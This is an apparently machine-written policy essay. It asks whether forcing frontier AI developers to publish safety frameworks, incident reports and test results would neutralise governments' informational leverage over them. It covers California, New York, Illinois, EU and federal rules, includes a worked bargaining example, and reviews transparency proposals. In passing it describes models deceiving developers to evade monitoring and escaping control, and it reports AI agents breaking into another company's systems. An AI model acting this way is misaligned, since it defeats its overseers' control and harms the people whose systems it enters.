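# Would mandatory public disclosure neutralize governments' informational leverage over AI developers?

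## What governments and the public each learn about AI developers

Governments learn some things about AI companies that the public does not, and an official may be able to use that knowledge to win concessions from a company. One proposed remedy is a law requiring companies to publish the same facts. Whether that would work depends first on what governments and the public each learn now, and how soon they learn it.

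A frontier developer is, loosely, a company that trains AI models at the limit of current ability. Legislators in the United States define the term by computation, because they needed something they could measure. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. An equally capable model trained with less computation falls outside the definition. The law's heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number of such companies at roughly five to eight, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

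These companies produce several kinds of document about risk. A safety framework is a company's standing plan for identifying dangerous capabilities, testing for them and responding when it finds one. A system card covers a single model and is issued at release, usually with a description of what the model can do, which tests the developer ran and what limits on use apply. An incident report is a notice to an authority that something has already gone wrong, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how the model behaves). Leading companies wrote frameworks and system cards before any law required them to, but they did so inconsistently, and California's legislators cited this inconsistency as a reason for making the reporting mandatory.

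### California's division

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. As of December 2026, it is the only one of the three American state laws on frontier AI whose requirements are in force.

Two of its documents are public. A large frontier developer must post its safety framework on its website and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company decides that a capability could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about such a capability, how it protects the weights of unreleased models, and how it handles the risks of using its own models internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. "Catastrophic risk" is defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The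 incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

The other public document is a transparency report, which a developer must publish by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this satisfies the law. Developers may redact both documents, chiefly to protect trade secrets and security. They must keep the unredacted text for five years, but SB 53 does not routinely require them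 to file it with the state, so officials and the public start with the same redacted version.

Internal use is the clearest case in SB 53 where the state learns something about a model that nobody else outside the company knows. A developer can use a model for its own research and coding well before it sells access to anyone. It has to publish a transparency report only when it deploys the model, which the statute defines as making it available to a third party, not counting outside evaluators. Until then, the public has only the general passages of the developer's framework. California's Office of Emergency Services also receives a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. The office must restrict these reports to staff with a specific need to know, and they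 are exempt from requests under the state's Public Records Act.

Incident reports follow a similar route, with shorter deadlines. A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police or a public safety agency rather than the office. These reports are also exempt from public records requests. The office or the state attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security, so a report can circulate widely within government without becoming public.

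SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident" limits what the state learns. Unauthorized access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized also counts. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Theft of a model's weights is therefore not a reportable incident if nobody is killed or injured, though most people in the field would consider it serious.

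From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The exemption that shields individual incident reports does not cover this report. It is hard to guess how much outsiders will learn from it. With so few developers in scope, a detailed account may let readers identify the company involved, which gives the office a reason to write in general terms.

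Governments also learn from developers' employees. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks when they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public, or that it has broken the law. It covers disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to act, but not disclosures to the press. Whistleblower reports to the state are also exempt from public records requests, so they inform officials but not the public.

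### New York, Illinois, the European Union and Congress

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' client alert *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the act uses the same thresholds as California's law and also requires developers to publish frameworks and transparency reports. The most relevant difference here is the deadline for reporting incidents to state regulators, which in New York is 72 hours, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent.

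Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, also takes effect on January 1, 2027, though the framework duty does not apply until 2028. Like New York's law, it sets a 72-hour deadline, and like California's, it requires quarterly summaries of internal-use risk, which go to the state's emergency management agency. LegiScan's tracking page, *IL SB0315*, lists an amendment to the state's Freedom of Information Act that exempts certain information connected with the law from disclosure.

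SB 315 goes further than its predecessors on audits. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, and the auditor may see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The private auditor therefore has privileged knowledge, under confidentiality terms, while the state gets no fuller text than the public does. This shows that confidentiality does not always give the government an informational advantage, although it does in the case of the quarterly summaries.

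The European Union regulates more models and more kinds of harm. Its AI Act applies to general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice spells out how their developers can meet the Act's safety duties. Brookings says that California makes companies post their safety frameworks, while the EU has companies submit theirs privately to regulators. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of nine state, international and industry frameworks, lists publication of the safety framework, redacted or summarized if necessary, among the obligations common to all nine, including the Code. Both descriptions can be true, since a regulator can hold the full document while the public reads a shorter one. If so, EU regulators learn more from safety frameworks than the public does, whereas in California both get the same text. The Code also requires incident reports, with deadlines that depend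 on severity.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, would keep the boundary between public and confidential information roughly where California put it, but confidential reports would go to a federal department. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, developers would publish frameworks, transparency reports and redacted audit reports. They would report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and large developers would also report catastrophic risks there, including those from internal use. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports. The bill defines incidents more broadly than California does, including theft of weights and loss of control even if no one is harmed. It would also bar states from imposing their own duties on these subjects, and the summary lists SB 53,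 RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the laws it targets.

That has not happened. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. In the same week, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws. The division could still shift without Congress. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are roughly as strict as the state's own, or stricter. A developer could then comply by following the federal rule, even if that rule did not require a report to California.

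### The US federal channel

The US federal government has a way to examine AI models itself, but most of the details are secret. It has no general disclosure statute for frontier developers.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, June 2, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to set up, among other things, a classified benchmarking process to measure the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals-intelligence service, decides which models cross that threshold after consulting other officials. Agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A company might therefore not know how its own model scored, in which case requiring it to publish what it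 knows would not reveal the score.

The agencies' other task was to develop a voluntary framework for access. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", organizations that receive it before general release. The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners. Confidentiality, nondisclosure and intellectual-property terms apply to the government's access. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though press accounts tend to describe them as a period before public release. The government can therefore have access to a model more than a month before the public does.

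The order also states that nothing in its review section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new models. On paper, a developer enters the review by choice. But the government still had other legal powers, and ten days later it used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, evaluates models before release under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had published some of its findings. In June 2026, administration officials directed the center to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the new order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources. CAISI was to keep evaluating models internally and working with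 other agencies.

The evidence for the instruction comes from those unnamed sources, but the halt in publishing is better supported. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that the center had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress had begun asking why. By November the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and two former officials told the AP that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The government therefore kept learning from the center's tests after the public had stopped learning from them, and this was not caused by a change in what companies publish.

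The White House then announced in August that it had met the deadline for the voluntary framework but would not release the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmarking but not the framework. A White House official conceded this but added that it "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

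Outsiders know about the framework's text only from people who attended briefings. According to their account in Axios' *Scoop*, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either phrase, and leaves out open models. The government would store the models it reviews in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who uses them. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models close to release instead of early versions, which would limit what the government sees of work in progress. Companies that were not invited to the meetings learned nothing directly. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) noted that the text was still not public on September 10. By early November the administration had declined to hand over key documents in a records lawsuit, according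 to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The public and some developers therefore lack access to the rules of the review as well as its results.

### Who receives what, and when

| Information | Rule or channel | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | SB 53 | Everyone | Already in force; 30 days to publish a material change |
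| Transparency report or system card | SB 53 | Everyone | By the day of deployment |
| Summary of risks from internal use | SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule |
| Critical safety incident | SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services; another suitable authority if danger is imminent | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
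| Critical safety incident | RAISE and SB 315 | State authorities | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Anonymized incident summary | SB 53 | California's legislature and governor | Yearly from January 1, 2027 |
| Redacted audit report | SB 315 | Everyone, including state authorities | 30 days after the developer receives it, from 2028 |
| Access to a covered frontier model | Order 14409 | Federal government, if the developer agrees | Up to 30 days before trusted partners |
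| Cyber benchmark results and threshold | Order 14409 | Federal agencies; developers and researchers "as appropriate" | No date for the public |
| CAISI's model evaluations | Agreements with five companies | Federal government | Before release; public reports halted in 2026 |
| Text of the voluntary framework | Order 14409 | Administration and invited companies | Since August 2026; unpublished |

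## What informational leverage is and how it works

A government has informational leverage over an AI developer when it can use what it knows about the developer to get something the developer would otherwise have refused, such as a later release date, longer access to a model or a change to its safeguards. Knowing more than the public does is not enough, since regulators in many industries hold confidential files that never affect a negotiation.

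Informational leverage is a government's ability to win concessions from a developer because it knows something about the developer that outsiders do not. Those outsiders include customers, competitors, investors, journalists, judges and foreign governments. The developer normally knows the fact too, and usually knows much more. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, argue that governments tend to be less well informed than industry, and point out that early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address foundation models (large models that serve as the base for many applications). A government that knows less than the developer can still have leverage if it knows more than outsiders do.

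Officials have other kinds of power that are easy to confuse with informational leverage. Coercive power is the ability to impose a burden by legal order. A valid order binds a company even if the reasons for it are public. Purchasing power is the ability to win concessions by granting or withdrawing contracts, clearances or access. A ministry that spends heavily on a company's models can press it for better terms even if the ministry knows only what is public.

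The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) drew a similar distinction in *Weaponised interdependence*, a study of how states exploit the hubs of international networks in finance and the internet. One such hub is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages for some 11,000 financial institutions. A state with jurisdiction over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect. It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Collecting information helps the state counter an adversary's moves, negotiate and shape how people see a dispute, whereas cutting off access hurts the target directly. Farrell and Newman add that a country's laws and institutions may allow it to do one and not the other.

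Informational leverage and purchasing power often occur together, as they do in Executive Order 14409, which set up the federal review. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* applies the chokepoint idea to the order. The classified benchmarking gives officials knowledge that outsiders lack. Officials also have a say over which trusted partners get a model early, which is purchasing power they would keep even if every test result were public.

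### The publication test

Since one official may hold all these powers at once, it helps to have a test for how much a concession depends on secrecy. The publication test is whether the leverage would survive if the same fact were already public. Suppose an agency learns from a confidential report that a model is good at cyberattacks, and persuades the developer to postpone its release. If the agency could have obtained the same postponement after reading about the capability in a published system card, secrecy contributed nothing.

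Exclusive knowledge can help a state in at least four ways, and publication affects each differently. Officials can threaten to reveal a fact, know how much delay or loss a developer can bear, use or prepare for a capability before others know it exists, and make claims about a model that nobody else can check.

### Threatening to reveal a fact

The simplest way to use a secret against someone is to threaten to reveal it, and the target's simplest defense is to reveal it first. In February 2019 Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, wrote in a public post that the National Enquirer, a tabloid, had threatened to publish intimate pictures of him. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon’s Jeff Bezos accuses the National Enquirer of extortion over intimate photos* (2019), Bezos said the tabloid wanted him to back off an investigation into how it had obtained his text messages and to make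 a false public statement. Fortune (2019) reported that the tabloid's parent company, American Media, said it had acted lawfully and had been negotiating in good faith.

By Bezos's account, the tabloid offered to stay silent in return for a concession. Once he had told the public about the pictures and the demand, that silence was worth much less. The pictures themselves stayed private, so the tabloid could still have embarrassed him somewhat by printing them. Publishing first weakens a threat only to the extent that it reveals what the other side could reveal, and the person who does it accepts part of the harm immediately to escape the demand.

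The case of David Letterman, an American talk-show host, is similar but less clear-cut, because criminal law had dealt with the threat before he told his audience about it. *David Letterman Reveals Extortion Plot and Confesses to Sex With Staffers* (James and Goldwert, 2009) reports that he told a studio audience about sexual relationships with members of his staff and about an attempt to extort $2 million from him. By then, according to ABA Journal's *Letterman Blackmail Suspect Pleads Guilty, Gets 6 Months*, his lawyer had secretly recorded the man responsible and handed him a fake check, and the police had made an arrest.

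An official cannot extract anything from a developer by threatening to reveal information the developer has already published on its website, so publication removes this form of leverage.

It is less clear that an official could make such a threat believable. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) models a threatener who cannot commit to carrying out the threat if the victim refuses to pay, or to dropping it if the victim pays. If carrying out the threat would harm the threatener, the threatener cannot extract any money. If carrying it out would benefit the threatener, success depends on whether the threatener can make the same threat again after the victim has paid. An official who leaked a developer's confidential report might well break the terms on which the government received it, and would give other companies a reason to share less. Most developers would probably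 consider a deliberate leak fairly unlikely. It is more likely when an official would gain politically from the disclosure, or when many offices hold copies of the report.

### Knowing how much a developer can bear

An official can also benefit from knowing a secret without intending to reveal it. In standard models of bargaining, the side that loses less by waiting gets the better deal, so it helps to know how long the other side can hold out.

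Economists have studied a similar problem in the regulation of monopolies. Conversable Economist's *The Nobel Prize to Jean Tirole* (2014) explains that a firm facing a price cap has an incentive to deceive the regulator about its costs to get a higher cap, then cut those costs and keep the profit. A regulator who knew the true costs could set a lower cap. If officials ask an AI developer to delay a release, the developer has a similar incentive to exaggerate what the delay would cost.

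Suppose a company tells officials it will lose a major customer if a release slips by more than two weeks. If its confidential filings show that the customer does not need the model for two months, the officials can safely ask for a six-week delay. Reporting schemes could easily supply such facts. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers give governments details of current and upcoming training runs, planned applications and usage statistics, all of which would be withheld from competitors and outside experts. They want to help governments understand and manage risk, but they list misuse by the intended recipients among the dangers of reporting.

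Publication would not remove this advantage. If the customer's timetable were public, the officials would still know it, and the developer still could not bluff them. Strictly speaking, this would no longer be informational leverage, since the officials would know nothing that others did not, but the developer might concede just as much. Publication could even weaken its position, because customers, competitors and any government that had not received the filings would also learn its limits. A developer protects itself against this kind of pressure by keeping the fact from the state, and a disclosure law does not help it do that.

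Knowing a developer's limits mostly strengthens the coercive or purchasing power that officials already have. Officials who know that a company cannot survive a three-month delay, for example, gain little unless they can cause one.

### Knowing before everyone else

China's rules on software vulnerabilities show how quickly the value of a head start can disappear. A vulnerability is a flaw in code that an attacker can exploit. Since September 2021, companies doing business in China have had to report vulnerabilities in their own products, or in products they use, to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovery. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch is available unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry.

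According to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), the ministry shares the reports with the Ministry of Public Security and with China's national computer emergency response team. That team's partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, the country's civilian intelligence service. The law firm Garrigues says that a supplier that finds a flaw in someone else's component must notify the component's maker immediately. The maker can therefore start work on a repair while the state already has the details of the flaw.

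The information is most useful during this interval to a state that wants to break into other people's computers. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, likens unpatched flaws to ammunition. Once the maker publishes the flaw and users install the patch, the same information gives access to very few computers. Cary and Del Rosso borrow a comparison with raspberries, which spoil fast, and describe a supply that needs constant renewal. Each year, 151 companies provide a separate Ministry of State Security database with at least 1,955 vulnerabilities. Publishing a flaw without a patch would end the state's exclusive knowledge but also reveal the flaw to every other attacker.

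Some evidence suggests that the early notice matters to the Chinese state. Microsoft observed hacking groups based in China using more previously unknown flaws after the rule took effect and called the rule a likely cause, although Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data does not make a trend. The ministry's treatment of Alibaba is more direct evidence. In November 2021, an Alibaba researcher found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and reported it privately to the foundation that maintains it. About a month later, the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because the company had not told the ministry directly and promptly, according to the Atlantic Council. The ministry thus defended its head start by withdrawing access to a partnership, which is a use of purchasing power.

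The comparison with AI has a limit. A state that learns of a new vulnerability gains an advantage over the people it wants to hack, but the company that reported the flaw may have nothing more to concede. Early knowledge of an AI capability gives officials leverage over the developer only if they use the time to prepare something the developer will have to deal with. They might draft an order, or agree among themselves on which organizations should receive the model first, before the company's customers know about the capability.

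Some proposals would deliberately give governments this time for defensive reasons. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers and researchers report dangerous capabilities to a central coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would alert the agencies and companies able to respond, giving them as much time as possible before the public found out. In one scenario, a developer discovers before release that a model is good at cyberattacks, and works with the government to use that ability to protect critical infrastructure. Officials could use the same few weeks to prepare for both the security threat and a negotiation with the developer.

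A head start fails the publication test by definition, since it ends once the public has the same information. In practice, the effect of disclosure depends on when the developer publishes. A developer that publishes its transparency report on the day of deployment complies with California's law, even if the federal government has already had the model for a month under Order 14409. Publishing then would not undo anything officials had done during that month.

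### Making claims that nobody else can check

Exclusive knowledge also lets officials make claims about a model that outsiders cannot verify. If an agency announces that a classified test showed a model to be dangerous, the developer's customers cannot repeat the test and have to decide whether to trust the agency.

The export-control directive that Anthropic received on June 12, 2026 comes close to this. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for all its customers. The letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, and complained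 that they had given it only verbal evidence. After reviewing a demonstration, the company concluded that the technique had found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find.

A senior administration official blamed Anthropic, saying its reckless response to concerns about Fable 5 had damaged the government's trust and led to the export controls (Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Both accounts come from parties to the dispute. If even Anthropic had received only verbal evidence, customers and members of Congress had very little basis for judging between them.

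The directive itself was coercive, and it bound Anthropic whether or not its grounds were secret. Any informational leverage came from how hard those grounds were to contest. An official who expects no informed challenge may find it easier to issue an order, or to get a concession by hinting at one.

Whether this kind of leverage survives depends on who publishes the evidence. If the government's evidence were public, independent researchers could try the jailbreak on several models and report whether Fable 5 was unusually vulnerable. But mandatory public disclosure is a duty on developers, and a developer cannot publish evidence it does not have. By its own account, Anthropic said publicly when it released Fable 5 that it did not expect any safeguards to be perfect. It also said it had spent weeks testing the model's safeguards with the US government, a British government institute and private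 organizations. Outsiders could not learn from any of this which jailbreak had alarmed officials or how serious it was.

The classified cyber benchmark in the White House order could cause the same difficulty more regularly. A developer's own published results would still give readers something to compare with an official claim, and a vague claim that conflicted with detailed public tests would be harder to believe. But those results could not settle a dispute about a test that only the government had seen.

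### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how these advantages combine with the state's other powers. Imagine that a developer has confidentially reported a serious weakness in one of its models, and that an official asks it to postpone a release. The company believes that if it refuses, there is a 30% chance that the weakness will come out, which would cost it $200 million in lost business. It also sees a 20% chance of an order that would take the model off the market, at a cost of $1 billion. Agreeing to the request would remove both risks. If the company cares only about its expected loss, the most it would concede is:

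(0.3 × $200 million) + (0.2 × $1 billion) = $60 million + $200 million = $260 million

This is the most the company would concede. An official who knows roughly what the limit is can demand close to that amount, while one who doesn't must ask for less or risk a refusal. The formula is rather crude. A company that would be ruined by a billion-dollar loss might concede more than $260 million to avoid the risk, and the two losses might overlap if an order itself exposed the weakness.

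Now suppose a law makes the company publish the weakness. Nobody can threaten to reveal it any longer, so the $60 million drops out of the calculation. The company is certain to bear the $200 million cost of exposure, but that cost gives the official no leverage because no concession can prevent it. The effect on the chance of an order is harder to predict. Outside scrutiny might reduce it, especially if officials had been relying on claims they could not defend in public, but public alarm might increase it by creating demand for action.

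| Situation (invented figures) | Chance of revelation × cost | Chance of an order × cost | Most the developer would concede | Loss already suffered through publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness is secret | 0.3 × $200m = $60m | 0.2 × $1bn = $200m | $260m | None |
| Published, chance of an order unchanged | None | 0.2 × $1bn = $200m | $200m | $200m |
| Published, scrutiny makes an order less likely | None | 0.1 × $1bn = $100m | $100m | $200m |
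| Published, alarm makes an order more likely | None | 0.3 × $1bn = $300m | $300m | $200m |

In all three cases, publication reduces the value of the threat to reveal from $60 million to zero. Yet the most that the official can extract ranges from $100 million to $300 million, depending only on the chance of an order. At a 26% chance, the expected cost of an order alone equals the original $260 million. If publication raises the chance from 20% to more than 26%, the developer is more exposed to official pressure than it was when it had a secret to protect.

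If the developer refuses the official's request, its total expected loss is higher after publication in every case. Even when scrutiny halves the chance of an order, the total is $300 million, compared with $260 million before publication. A developer could therefore have less to fear from officials and still oppose the law. The $200 million figure may be too high for an industry-wide rule, though, because customers who read about weaknesses in every company's models have less reason to leave any one company.

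The result also depends on how much harm the state can do by lawful order. If an order would cost the company $1 billion, the threat to reveal the secret accounts for only 23% of the original ceiling. If an order could cost the company no more than $200 million, the ceiling would be $100 million and the threat would account for 60% of it. Publication would then remove most of the pressure on the developer, provided that the chance of an order did not rise. In practice, the effect of publication depends chiefly on what governments can order without holding a secret, and on whether publicity makes them more or less likely to issue such orders.

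## The argument that publication removes the state's advantage

Most people who want AI developers to publish more are worried about the developers, and want outsiders to be able to catch unsafe practices before they cause harm. Some also hope that publication will weaken officials who would otherwise be almost the only people outside a company to know what it has built. Confined to informational leverage and put as strongly as possible, their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

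1. Informational leverage rests on a government knowing something about a developer that outsiders do not.
2. Developers can publish the facts that matter.
3. Outsiders who receive these facts can understand them in time.
4. Courts, legislators, journalists, customers and rival companies will act on what they have understood.
5. The government therefore loses its advantage.

This is a reconstruction from the work of several authors, most of whom claim less than the conclusion.

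### What the argument needs

Informational leverage depends by definition on exclusive knowledge, but a government can also put pressure on a developer in ways that don't. Even if the argument is sound, publication removes only the informational share of the government's leverage. In the worked example above, that share shrank as the cost of a possible order grew.

Mandatory disclosure can remove the state's advantage only if developers know the facts that matter, a law can compel them to publish those facts, and the facts are safe enough to release. Developers must also publish before officials have used their head start.

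Outsiders then need enough skill, time and computing power to work out what the material means. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) gives some grounds for optimism. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and helped run its study of the risk that AI companies lose control of their systems. For months, only a small group inside METR could see and discuss what the companies had sent. Once the redactions were done and the group could talk to more people, new considerations came up. The extra readers were Cotra's professional peers, so this is weak evidence of how well judges or legislators would understand such material.

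The argument's least often stated premise is that outsiders will act on what companies disclose. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* calls transparency the only viable check on AI companies in the absence of binding regulation, because outside experts could spot flaws in the companies' safety testing. But someone must still be able to make the companies fix those flaws.

The same gap appears when the pressure comes from an official. Suppose an agency tells a developer that its model failed a safety test and asks for a two-month delay, but published records show that the test is worthless. Even if every expert in the field knows this, a developer that can't get a court, committee or newspaper to take up the case must still either accept the delay or anger the agency. A defender of the argument could reply that the agency must then have been relying on some other power.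 By the publication test that would be correct, but the developer would still face the same choice.

A threat to reveal a developer's weakness works only if customers or investors would respond to the news, so anyone who believes in informational leverage already assumes that some outsiders act. But a customer who leaves punishes the developer, while restraining an official usually takes a judge, a legislator or a journalist, who may be slower or less interested.

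In 2026, outsiders acted on a public incident, though against a company rather than a government. In July, AI agents run by OpenAI got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without authorization. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), an advocacy group sued OpenAI in a California court on September 29, asking for an order to keep its agents out of other people's computers. OpenAI called the suit meritless. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing the next day, at least two months after the intrusion, whereas the federal review of an unreleased model lasts at most 30 days.

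The delay may be partly because the facts came out slowly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a small nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, complained to Lawfare in August that OpenAI was releasing details of the incident bit by bit. Fuller publication might have produced a faster response.

Legislators were slower still. In early September, Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, reported that Congress was busy with other things during a week of revelations about AI safety. Three months later, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills on frontier AI, including a revised FRONTIER Act. None would override stronger state laws, and all three would give the government power to block dangerous models. If publicity helped to produce these bills, it led legislators to propose giving the government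 more coercive power, which is not the kind of action the argument depends on.

### Secrets shared by companies and the White House

Kokotajlo has linked secrecy to officials' power since at least October 2024, when he and Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, published *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* in TIME. The two disagreed about SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's governor had just vetoed, but they agreed that companies might build highly capable systems known only to themselves and, perhaps, to the "upper echelon of the American government". They considered such an imbalance of power incompatible with a republic.

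Ball and Kokotajlo proposed four measures, which could be laws or voluntary commitments. A company would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability, as defined by its own safety plan, but would not have to explain how it achieved that capability. It would publish the goals and principles it trains its models to follow. It would also publish its safety cases, meaning its explanations of why its models will behave as intended or at least will not cause a catastrophe. These could contain redactions and would not need a regulator's approval. Finally, employees who reported extreme risks or violations of the law would have legal protection.

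The rule on new capabilities bears most directly on informational leverage. California's law lets a developer wait to disclose until it deploys a model. Under this proposal, the public would hear as soon as the company knew, which would leave officials little or no head start. But Ball and Kokotajlo also offered a variant in which the federal AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, would help make the announcement and could keep the company anonymous. The institute would presumably know which company had the capability, so officials would keep the fact most useful for putting pressure on that company.

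In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo (2025) guessed that companies typically announced a frontier capability three to nine months after it first appeared internally. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He predicted that the leaders of an AGI project would try to keep it secret for longer because they would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a shutdown.

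The company's leaders would still want to tell the White House. A president who learned of the project from a whistleblower might close it, but one the company had already asked for help with security would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. Only a few company leaders and selected people from the executive branch would then read reports about the system's dangers and decide which to take seriously. Kokotajlo compared this to the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from Congress, partly because they feared Congress would cut off the money, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union.

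In this scenario, officials and the company jointly keep a secret from everyone else. This differs from an official using a secret to pressure a reluctant company. But cooperation could turn into coercion, because a company whose project survives only if the White House stays quiet would find it hard to refuse White House demands.

Kokotajlo had opposed openness because he thought it would set off a race that the least careful developer would win. By 2025 he believed that the race was happening anyway, and that China's government would find out what was going on whether or not the American public did. He now wanted companies to publish their best internal scores on capability tests and keep a public safety case up to date. He also wanted at least ten thousand outside researchers to have monitored access to models still used only internally, with the weights kept secret.

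### Total research transparency

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a much more radical proposal, *AI 2040*. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its six authors, including Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, want to delay superintelligence until 2040. Superintelligence here means AI that is better than the best humans at everything, as well as faster and cheaper. They recommend Plan A, a deal under which the United States and China jointly regulate frontier AI and almost all AI research becomes public, which the authors call total research transparency.

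The plan separates inference data centers from research data centers. Inference data centers run finished models for customers, much as they do today, and most ordinary conversations stay private. Companies train models and run experiments in research data centers, which they still own but which are grouped on shared campuses. Auditors and monitoring devices from both governments ensure that each company logs what it does there.

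The logs go into two internal databases. An opaque database holds the model weights, the activations (the numbers a model computes as it runs), and some of the training data and training settings. Nobody can view it directly, including the company's own staff. The other database holds everything else, such as code, prompts and the written reasoning that models produce on the way to an answer. People outside the campus cannot open this one directly, but they can request things from it, for example by having an AI system search it and write a short report on some line of research.

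Whatever leaves the campus also goes into a free public database. The plan caps outgoing data at about 1 megabyte per second, and people bid for this capacity in a continuous auction. A megabyte is roughly 300 pages of plain text, so code and reports can get out quickly. Model weights are far larger. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would need the entire channel for more than three weeks, and anyone could inspect a copy of what was leaving. The cap is therefore mainly a defense against theft of the weights.

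Anyone could also buy computing time in a research data center and experiment on models still in training, with the same access as the company's researchers. This would improve public understanding more than any report, because people could test claims about a model themselves. But total transparency would let research secrets leak to hidden projects, a harm that the authors estimate and accept.

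They also describe a weaker option called filtered transparency. Researchers work on computers inside a guarded boundary, where American and Chinese auditors see enough to check that both countries are keeping the agreement. Researchers may go home, and model weights may leave for the inference data centers. Reports may leave, with light or heavy redaction, if both sides approve them. The public depends on a fairly small group of insiders to find the flaws in each safety case. The auditors would know things about a developer that its customers, most legislators and the courts did not, much as officials do under confidential reporting.

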